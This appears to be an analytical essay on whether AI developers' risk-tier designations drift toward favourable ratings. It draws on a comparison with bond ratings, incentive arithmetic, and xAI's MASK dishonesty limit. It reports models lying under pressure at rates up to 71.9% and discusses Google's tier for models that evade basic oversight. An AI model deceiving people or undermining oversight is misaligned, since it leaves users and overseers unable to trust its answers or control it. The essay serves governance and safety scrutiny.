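# Grade inflation in the risk tiers that frontier AI developers assign to their models

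## What AI risk tiers are and what it would mean to inflate them

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, sort their models by how much serious harm the models could help cause. Each company has a written safety framework that sets out a few ordered levels, called risk tiers, for each kind of danger it covers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each tier has its own safeguards. A model in a low tier can go on sale with ordinary precautions, while one in a higher tier needs tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse before release. A model in the top tier may need these protections while the developer is still building it. The formal decision to place a model in a tier is called a designation, and the company that trained the model and hopes to sell it nearly always makes that decision.

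The term "grade inflation" comes from schools and universities, where it means that marks rise while the work stays the same. In AI, it refers to the suspicion that models' risk ratings drift or bunch toward the lower-risk tiers, which are the favourable ones. The tier names can mislead because names like High and Critical mark the worse tiers, unlike a high credit rating, which is good.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve set explicit capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories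 to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European code and also has an older tier system.

### How a model gets its tier

A model can be in different tiers for different risks, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. High and Critical are the only named tiers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so a model below High has no tier name.

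The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone (or the AI system itself) could use the model's abilities to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The tiered part of the framework covers a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible causal path to harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the potential harm must be severe. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must either take effect immediately or be irreversible. For Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI's scenarios included a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions.

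A developer uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the described or measured ability at which a model enters a higher-risk tier. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can invent a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

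Neither condition contains a number, and the tests provide only indirect evidence of whether a model meets either one. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may meet the condition. On a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI had less basis for setting thresholds on harder tests of biological design. It set several of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

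Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question looks less able than it is. On one biology test, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Under the framework, testers should approximate the most that a determined attacker could extract, and any single result counts as a lower bound on what the model can do.

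The developer then weighs all the evidence, a step the OpenAI framework describes as "holistic judgment", with the test scores as one input. In biology, Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High, though OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become saturated (models now score so high on them that they can no longer support a finding of safety). OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, because it could not make a rule-out, a finding that the model is below a capability threshold. That is weaker than a finding that Astra can guide a novice to a weapon. OpenAI did make a rule-out for Critical, the next tier up, where Astra fell short on all four design tests, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on the closest. It also made a rule-out for High in self-improvement, where Astra scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, below the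 indicative threshold.

OpenAI based its cybersecurity decision on demonstrations. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, under instructions to supervise for safety but offer no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for the browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. No score can establish whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems"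 or to an attack strategy that is new from end to end. OpenAI judged that the evidence as a whole met the threshold.

At OpenAI, that judgement is made by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group reads a report on the model's capabilities, decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A designation can come in stages. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It made the firm designation on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

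These tiers trigger expensive requirements. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections, and at first it opened the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. It released the model two days after the designation. A tier describes what a model could do without safeguards, and the developer decides separately whether the safeguards make it safe to release.

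### Three frameworks, three scales

Other developers follow much the same sequence, but they divide the scale at different points and assign the decision to different people. They also revise their documents often. OpenAI's current framework is version 2, from April 2025, and the company is drafting a replacement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is the fifth version since February. Except for the version number, the Anthropic entries below come from the April text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1.

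| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025), rewrite under way | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Levels | Four capability thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI, automated research | High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Tracked Capability Levels (significant harm) and Critical Capability Levels (severe harm); not every area has both |
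| What follows from a higher level | Planned protections for that threshold, and an argument about the remaining risk in a public Risk Report | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Measures that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level; at a Critical level, also a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees | The "appropriate governance function" |

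Many readers will know Anthropic for its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which once formed a scale with a list of required controls at each level. Since February 2026 the company has used the term only for protections that already exist, such as the ASL-3 set it applies against known chemical and biological weapons. For future models, Anthropic asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make. Its four thresholds mostly cover separate dangers, and only the two about weapons form anything like a scale. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on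 the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must approve it too.

Google adds an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. The threshold is set low enough to give warning before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and what to do. Google does not name the people who accept the remaining risk, and it concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

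AI developers define their risk tiers differently. OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds and Google has one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy has none, so the skills that made Astra a Critical model would not by themselves have met any of its thresholds. The same label can also mean different things. Google's Critical level for biological weapons concerns help to attackers with low to medium resources, which sounds closer to OpenAI's High (help to novices with known threats) than to OpenAI's Critical (help to experts with new ones). The thresholds for AI research differ even more. A model reaches High at OpenAI when its effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of Anthropic's two tests for the corresponding threshold is whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at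 competitive cost. Comparing two companies' designations therefore requires reading both definitions.

### What "grade inflation" could mean

People who complain of grade inflation may mean that ratings are too favourable now, that standards have loosened over time, or that ratings are compressed, meaning bunched in one or two levels so that they no longer distinguish what they rate. These claims are easy to confuse because they are often true together, but one can be true without the others.

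Suppose dangerous ability is measured on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, with tier boundaries at 50, 70 and 90. Three models with true abilities of 60, 80 and 95 belong in the second, third and fourth tiers. If a developer puts them in the first, second and third instead, every rating is too favourable, but the models are still in separate tiers and in the right order, so there is no compression. If the developer has always rated this way, its standards haven't loosened either.

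A different developer might be cautious in its first year and put a model with an ability of 60 in the third tier, then put an equally able model in the second tier a year later. Its standard has loosened, but the newer rating is the correct one. A third developer might put all three models in the fourth tier, which is compression with ratings that are too harsh.

Strictly, inflation means ratings more favourable than the evidence warrants, judged by a fixed standard. The last two cases do not meet that definition, though a chart of the ratings might look suspicious. The three claims also require different evidence. To show that a rating is too favourable now, a critic needs a measure of the model's ability that is independent of the developer's conclusion, plus an agreed reading of the threshold. To show loosening, the critic needs ratings of equally able models from two dates, or a threshold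 whose wording has changed (the frameworks have been revised many times). To show compression, the critic needs evidence that the models differ in the ability the tiers are supposed to track.

Finding many models in one tier is therefore weak evidence of grade inflation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The companies may have been copying each other's caution. But they also build similar systems and compete to match each other's abilities, so their models may have been similar enough that an honest rater would have grouped them the same way.

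The same ambiguity exists inside one company. On the viral design test mentioned above, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so giving both models the same tier on that evidence would reflect their similar performance. On a set of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI built, Astra succeeded at ten and Sol at one, so a shared tier would need an explanation. It might still be correct, since a tier covers a range and both models could fall inside it. Ratings that differ between models can also be inaccurate, as the example of the developer who placed everything one tier too low shows.

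### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit ratings are the obvious place to look for a precedent. They have existed for more than a century, and people have long complained that they are too generous.

A company or government that wants to borrow from many lenders at once sells bonds, which are promises to pay interest and return the money on a set date. The borrower is called the issuer, and the people who buy the bonds are investors. Few investors have time to study every issuer's finances, so they rely on rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which publish an opinion, in the form of a letter grade, on how likely the issuer is to pay in full and on time. At S&P and Fitch, the grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, with pluses and minuses in between. D stands for default, the issuer's failure to pay what it owes.

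The most important boundary on this scale separates investment-grade bonds, rated BBB− or better, from speculative or "junk" bonds, which are rated lower. Many funds and insurers have rules that limit how much speculative debt they may hold, so a downgrade (a lowering of the grade) from BBB− to BB+ can cost an issuer far more than one from AA to AA−. The borrower who sells the bond usually also pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

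Most of these roles have a counterpart in AI.

| Credit ratings | AI risk tiers |
|---|---|
| Issuer, who wants to sell a bond | Developer, who wants to release a model |
| Agency, which assigns the grade | Usually the developer again, through its safety staff and executives |
| Investor, who relies on the grade and bears the loss | Customers, governments and the public |
| Letter grade | Risk tier |
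| High grade, such as AAA | Favourable rating, in a lower-risk tier |
| Investment-grade line | Capability threshold that brings costly safeguards |
| Downgrade | Escalation, a move to a higher-risk tier |
| Default | Severe harm of the kind in the threat model |

The main difference is in the second row. The issuer pays the rating agency, but the agency is a separate firm with other clients and its own reputation to protect. Astra's designation came from a committee of OpenAI leaders who reported to other OpenAI leaders. Outside organisations such as Irregular contributed test results, but none of them assigned the tier. The equivalent in the bond market would be companies grading their own debt and publishing their reasoning. Findings about agencies therefore don't transfer directly to developers. Some pressures on an agency, such as the fear of losing a client to a more generous rival,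 have no exact equivalent inside a developer, and a developer has a stake in the sale of its model that no agency has in the sale of a bond.

The other rows also fit loosely. An investor who distrusts a grade can refuse the bond or demand a higher interest rate, but someone whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack never had the chance to refuse the model. Bonds default often enough that anyone can check whether the lower grades did worse, but harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe doesn't happen often enough for such a check. A bond's grade also accounts for protections such as collateral, while an AI tier leaves out safeguards. A lenient developer can therefore put a model in the right tier and then accept safeguards that are too weak, which is dangerous even though the rating isn't inflated.

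## Why a few broad tiers with costly thresholds invite favourable ratings

A developer can give its model too favourable a rating without hiding or misreading any evidence, if it weighs the consequences of a mistake differently from the public. Simple arithmetic shows how far apart their conclusions can be.

Let p be the probability, given all the test results, that a model is over a capability threshold. Escalation costs K, including safeguards, delay and lost sales. If the developer clears a model that is over the threshold, the expected harm is L, and the developer bears a share s of it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Assume for simplicity that escalation prevents the harm completely. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of pL for society and psL for the developer. Society does better to escalate when p exceeds K/L. A developer that counts only its own costs escalates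 when p exceeds K/(sL).

If K is 1, L is 20 and s is 0.25, society's cut-off is 5% and the developer's is 20%. Clearing a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold carries an expected loss of 2 for society, twice the cost of escalation, but only 0.5 for the developer. The developer therefore clears it, even if everyone agrees on the 10%. The same happens to every model between 5% and 20%, and if society's 5% is the fixed standard, all of these ratings are inflated in the strict sense. Below 5% and above 20%, the developer's interest and the public's lead to the same designation. The amount of inflation therefore depends on how often the evidence leaves a model between the two cut-offs. Decisive tests leave few models there because they push p towards 0 or 1.

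| Change | Society's cut-off | Developer's cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (K = 1, L = 20, s = 0.25) | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| K doubles to 2 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| L doubles to 40 | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5 points |
| s rises to 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| s falls to 0.05 | 5% | 100% | 95 points |

The developer's cut-off is always 1/s times society's, so the gap between them is (K/L)(1/s − 1). Stricter safeguards raise K and widen the gap, which works against attempts to make a tier safer by demanding more of it. A larger L narrows the gap, but each mistake within it does more damage. Legal liability changes s directly. At s = 0.05, the developer gains nothing from escalating even a model it knows to be over the threshold.

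K also probably differs between the developer and society. A delay that sends customers to a rival hurts the developer much more than it hurts society, but a delay can also deprive users of a useful product for months, a loss the developer doesn't bear. A reputation for caution may also be worth money to the developer. The arithmetic gives the direction of the pressure under plausible values, but we need evidence to tell whether real developers face those values or give in to the pressure.

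### Why raters choose broad grades

The same gap would exist on a scale with a hundred levels. Economists have asked why raters so often publish only a broad grade, such as "pass" or "B", when they have more detailed information, and some of their explanations are favourable to broad grades.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a monopoly certifier that learns the exact quality of a seller's goods and chooses in advance how much to tell buyers. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and every seller gets a certificate that reveals nothing. Buyers pay the average, 50, for certified goods and nothing for uncertified goods, because they assume the worst about them. Even the worst seller will therefore pay a fee of up to 50 for an empty certificate, and the certifier couldn't collect more by revealing more. Lizzeri also found that competition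 between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

In *Grading Exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos considered students who care mainly about their rank in the class. If the teacher publishes exact scores, a very able student has little reason to study because they may outrank weaker students anyway. With broad grades, an able student who doesn't study risks getting the same grade as everyone else. Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that when abilities differ widely, the grading scheme that motivates the most effort is always coarse, with fewer A's than there are top students. Broad risk tiers could similarly motivate an AI developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model to keep it below a threshold.

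Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2018) makes the best case for broad categories. It shows that when applying is voluntary and costs the seller money, a certifier who wants to inform the public can do so better with broad grades than with exact ones, because more sellers apply. Suppose again that quality runs from 0 to 100, and that applying costs 20. Under exact grades, a seller of quality 30 would pay 20 to earn a price of 30, so it does better to stay out and be priced with the other sellers who didn't apply. In equilibrium, everyone below 40 stays out. If the certifier replaces the exact grades between 20 and 40 with a single grade, "20 to 40", buyers pay 30 for that grade. Sellers in that range are then willing to apply, and only those below 20 stay out. Buyers now guess quality within two groups of width 20 instead of one of width 40, which cuts their average squared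 error for sellers below 40 to a quarter of what it was.

These results apply only partly to AI. A developer that rates its own model collects no certification fee, so it lacks the motive Lizzeri identified for withholding information, although it benefits when a model just under a threshold shares a tier with harmless ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is strongest where companies can decline to take part. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and a demanding scale with many levels would probably not have persuaded them to publish one. The argument is weaker in California, where large developers must publish a framework. Developers also often publish the scores behind a tier, as OpenAI did for Astra, so readers lose less information from a broad tier than they would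 from a bare pass.

### The jump at the line

The larger problem with broad tiers is that the tier determines which safeguards a model needs, however finely the developer reports its scores. Suppose dangerous ability is scored from 0 to 100. If the cost of safeguards rose evenly along the scale, lowering any model's rating by two points would save 2% of the full cost. If the full cost instead applies from 70 upwards, lowering the rating by two points saves nothing for a model at 40 but avoids the entire cost for a model at 71. The developer then has no incentive to make such a small change to most models' ratings, but a strong incentive to do so for the few near the threshold.

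Bond issuers face a jump like this at the investment-grade line. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris modelled an agency whose high grades bring investors a regulatory advantage, such as permission to hold less capital against a bond. In their model, the advantage always increases the number of highly rated bonds. A modest advantage can make the grades either more or less informative. Once the advantage is large enough, the agency no longer finds it worthwhile to investigate, because issuers will pay for the regulatory benefit even if the grade carries no information. No agency sells AI tiers, but the saving from a favourable tier has a similar effect. The larger the saving, the weaker the developer's reason to look hard for evidence that would put its model in a less favourable tier.

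Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

### Adding a tier in the middle

More tiers would mean smaller jumps between them. In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and don't require a safety case. Of the two so far, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to work out its own circumstances and get around basic oversight.

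The earlier arithmetic suggests that adding a middle tier can both help and hurt the public. Suppose the middle tier costs 0.2 and prevents half of the harm, while full escalation still costs 1 and prevents all of it. The developer now takes the middle option from p = 8%, where before it did nothing until 20%, so the public is better protected in that range. But the developer also stays in the middle tier until p reaches 32%, because below that point its share of the extra harm prevented is worth less than the extra 0.8. Between 20% and 32%, the public gets half the protection it had before, although society would want to move to the full tier at 8%. A middle tier can therefore let a developer avoid the top one, especially if the boundary between them is unclear.

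Google's boundary is unclear in this way. For weapons, both levels concern uplift, or practical help, to the same kind of attacker, and they differ only in whether the resulting harm would be "severe" or "significant but not severe". Two Google assessors could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about its tier. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the earlier layer of protection but objected that Google doesn't explain what this distinction means in practice. The glossary that Google added to the same version doesn't settle it either. OpenAI, by contrast, puts rough numbers on severe harm.

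### Words, numbers and baselines

Most developers write their thresholds in words. The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks in force in late 2025 and judged those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to be mainly qualitative, with partial exceptions for automated AI research. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) attributes the lack of numbers to a lack of historical data. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components fail, but AI developers have no such records, and their figures often come from asking experts.

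That is a fair reason for not inventing a number, but it means the wording of the threshold also has to be interpreted. If "significant uplift" has a strict reading and a loose one, the same evidence might give p = 3% on the first and 30% on the second, and a developer with a stake in the answer can choose the reading it prefers without lying. A numerical limit removes that freedom and is easier for outsiders to check, but it may be based on something only loosely connected to the danger, and a developer can train its model to stay within it.

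A threshold also needs a baseline, since "uplift" means help beyond what people already have. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, from a marginal one that includes whatever is currently on the market. A fixed baseline is hard for a company to keep if its rivals don't. A marginal baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive models makes an attack 3% more likely to succeed than the one before, the attack ends up about a third more likely to succeed, though no single release adds much. All ten could receive a favourable rating under an honest reading of the rule. In June 2025, when the Forum wrote, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, while Meta asked whether a model allowed "net new" outcomes compared with existing tools, including other companies' models.

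### Margins, alarms and the burden of proof

Developers can allow for error by acting before a model reaches a tier's threshold. The European Union's code calls for safety margins that account for uncertainty and for the failure of safeguards. Google's alert thresholds serve this purpose. Unlike a tracked level, an alert only prompts a closer look. If that look shows that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. It may also do so if rapid progress has made the buffer too small. Moving a threshold that triggered an alert too early is sensible, but the company that makes this decision would also bear the burden of acting on the alert.

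When evidence is weak, a model's rating can depend on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold before testing, and a test catches half of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A clean result lowers the probability to 5.3%. If the rule is "escalate unless you can show that the model is below the threshold", with society's 5% as the standard, the developer must still escalate. A clean result on a better test, which catches 90% of dangerous models, would lower the probability to 1.1% and clear the model. If the rule is "escalate only if you can show that the model is above the threshold", a clean result on either test clears the model, and the developer has no reason to pay for the better one. Requiring the developer to show that the model is below the threshold therefore gives it a reason to use better tests.

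The duty also produces false alarms. When developers escalate models that each have a 10% chance of being above the threshold, nine in ten are below it. OpenAI accepted this risk when it treated Astra as High in biology because it couldn't rule out that rating. As tests saturate, developers will escalate more models for that reason, and the ratings may bunch in a harsh tier.

Google's framework has thresholds of both kinds. A model reaches the stealth level if Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. For AI research, a model reaches the lower of the two Critical levels when people have already used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Under that wording, Google would escalate only after the effect it should guard against has occurred, though an alert threshold may give some warning. The GovAI post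 also criticises the stealth level, because it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. The strictness of such a threshold therefore depends on what the developer counts as doubt.

### xAI's 50% limit

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, tried a plain number. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) made it a criterion for deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below "1 out of 2" on a public test called MASK. The limit concerns a tendency to lie, which xAI treats as a factor in loss of control, so it isn't a capability threshold in the strict sense. It works in the same way, however, with release on one side of the line and a costly delay on the other.

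MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers put the AI model in a situation that rewards lying and record its answer, then establish separately what it answers when nothing pushes it to lie. They count a lie if its neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them. A limit of one in two is generous, and Grok 4, xAI's leading model at the time, was already under it at 43%. These are the later results from xAI's own documents:

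| Date | Model and mode | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| September 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| September 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| November 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% |
| November 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% |
| April 7, 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent (modified test) | 27% |

The first model xAI released under the limit, six days after publishing it, exceeded it by almost 22 points. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit. It attributes the score partly to safety training, which had taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent. xAI added that the model was intended for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*,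 a post on the forum LessWrong, called this a violation. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued that a coding agent, which acts on its own, may well pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot.

xAI had left itself some room. The last section of the August framework allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The model card doesn't invoke that passage or weigh any benefits, so the criticism stands on a plain reading. A limit that yields to an exception nobody has to argue for isn't much of a limit.

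The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI's next release exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI found that adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. It left those sentences out of the model's deployed instructions and recommended that customers who care about truthfulness add them.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) then reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, one point under the limit. Gallagher mistakenly reports this as an honesty rate. The limit was still in xAI's framework of December 2025, but by April the company was using a modified version of the test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 has no numerical limit, and it refers to risk tiers and safety margins without stating any.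 Since then, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has reported a rate of 0.67% on a regraded version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. It describes the result as a release indicator, not a pass/fail test. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% on the same version, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Because the grading changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 49% reflects a real drop in dishonesty.

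### What it would take to show manipulation

Chance alone could easily have produced Grok 4.1 Thinking's score of 49% against a limit of 50%, though it looks suspicious. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a rate near one half is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about one time in four. For the same reason, the score is poor evidence that Grok 4.1 Thinking met the limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed a score of about 47.4% or less. If xAI had required that modest margin, Grok 4.1 Thinking would have failed and the Non-Thinking version would have passed. Sampling error doesn't matter for Grok Code Fast 1, which scored about 15 standard errors over the limit.

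xAI's earlier releases also weaken the case for a motive. It had already released one model that scored 71.9% and another that reached 63% in one of its modes. Both scores were over its own limit, so it had little need to manipulate a later score to get under it. The criticism in August may have made the limit matter more by November, but we can't tell that from the scores alone.

Economists look for manipulation at a threshold by comparing how many cases fall just on the favourable side with how many fall just beyond it. Justin McCrary set out a standard version of this test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008). Without manipulation, the number of cases should change smoothly across the threshold, so an excess just on the favourable side and a shortage just beyond it suggests that someone is influencing the results.

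To apply this to AI, an investigator would need many scores on the same test, with the same grading and the same limit. The scores would have to include those of unreleased models and earlier versions of released ones. Otherwise the rule itself would create the pattern, because a developer that honestly holds back every model that fails will publish only passing scores. The investigator would also want a comparison, such as scores from before the limit existed, or the pattern around 40% and 60%, where nothing depended on the result.

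An investigator needs many scores near the limit to detect manipulation. If honest scores there are equally likely to fall on either side, about 30 independent scores give an 80% chance of detecting manipulation that puts three-quarters of scores on the favourable side. If the manipulation puts only 60% there, the investigator needs close to 200. While its limit was in force, xAI published five scores on the unmodified test, from three models, and two of the five were over the limit.

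Even a clear cluster of scores just inside the limit could have several causes. The developer might have made its models more honest and stopped once they passed, which is roughly the limit's purpose. It might instead have trained them on questions like those in the test, or run the test several times and reported the best result. A second honesty test that the developer had never seen would help to separate these explanations, because a real improvement should carry over to it.

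This kind of check is impossible when a threshold is defined by words such as "significant" or "severe", because there is no numerical cutoff near which scores could cluster. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are more promising because they are numerical, but the company would still have to publish results for models and versions that never went on sale.

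## Who pays the rater, and what a developer gains from a favourable tier

Arithmetic can show that a rater has an incentive to be lenient, but not that real raters act on it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the bond market, because rating agencies there once changed who paid them, and their ratings from before and after the change survive.

### From selling manuals to charging borrowers

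John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds, and three other publishers had joined the business by 1924. They sold their manuals to investors, so a rater who graded borrowers too generously risked losing readers. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from holding bonds that the recognised manuals classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* argues that these rules gave private opinions the force of law. Under them, a borrower needed a good grade to reach many potential lenders.

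In the early 1970s the large credit rating agencies began to charge issuers instead of investors. Nobody has a definitive explanation for the switch, but photocopiers had made the agencies' manuals easy to copy, and the unexpected bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad may have left issuers more willing to pay for reassurance. The danger was that an agency might raise a grade to stop the issuer from taking its business elsewhere. White (2009) told the US Senate that three smaller agencies still charged investors.

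The issuer-pays model then operated for more than thirty years before the mortgage ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008, which is a reason to doubt that the fee alone explains the collapse.

### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared.

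Comparing the two agencies' grades for the same bond removes most other explanations, because a recession or a change in the issuer's finances should have affected both grades. The rise in S&P's grades appeared only in bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from leniency, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. S&P might have changed its methods in 1974 for some unrelated reason, but a general change would not obviously have produced that pattern.

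The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues (2011) summarise the average rise as about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category while the rest stayed the same. The rise cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

The study can't show which agency was right. Investors who pay for ratings have interests too. A fund about to buy a bond would like a harsh grade and a low price, while a fund that already owns it would like the opposite. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that investor-paid ratings lean towards clients' positions, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. S&P may therefore have been too strict before 1974 instead of too lenient afterwards. Jiang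 and colleagues have good evidence that payment changed a rating standard, but to call the result inflation, they would also need a fixed benchmark, such as how often bonds with each grade defaulted.

A rater can also fail its clients by putting in too little effort. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, modelled an agency whose effort nobody can observe. They found that rating errors are larger when the firm seeking money orders the rating than when investors do. But investors order ratings too often, including when the information isn't worth its cost, so either arrangement can be better for society. Similarly, an AI developer can report every test result truthfully and still put too little effort into eliciting its model's capabilities.

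### Adjustments that mostly went up

The agencies' most notorious ratings were for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income is divided among layers of investors, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so they lose money only if a large part of the pool fails. The agency uses a statistical model to calculate how much of the deal is safe enough to be rated AAA. The bank arranging the deal wants that share to be large, because AAA investors accept the lowest interest. The agency's staff can then choose a different share from the one the model calculated.

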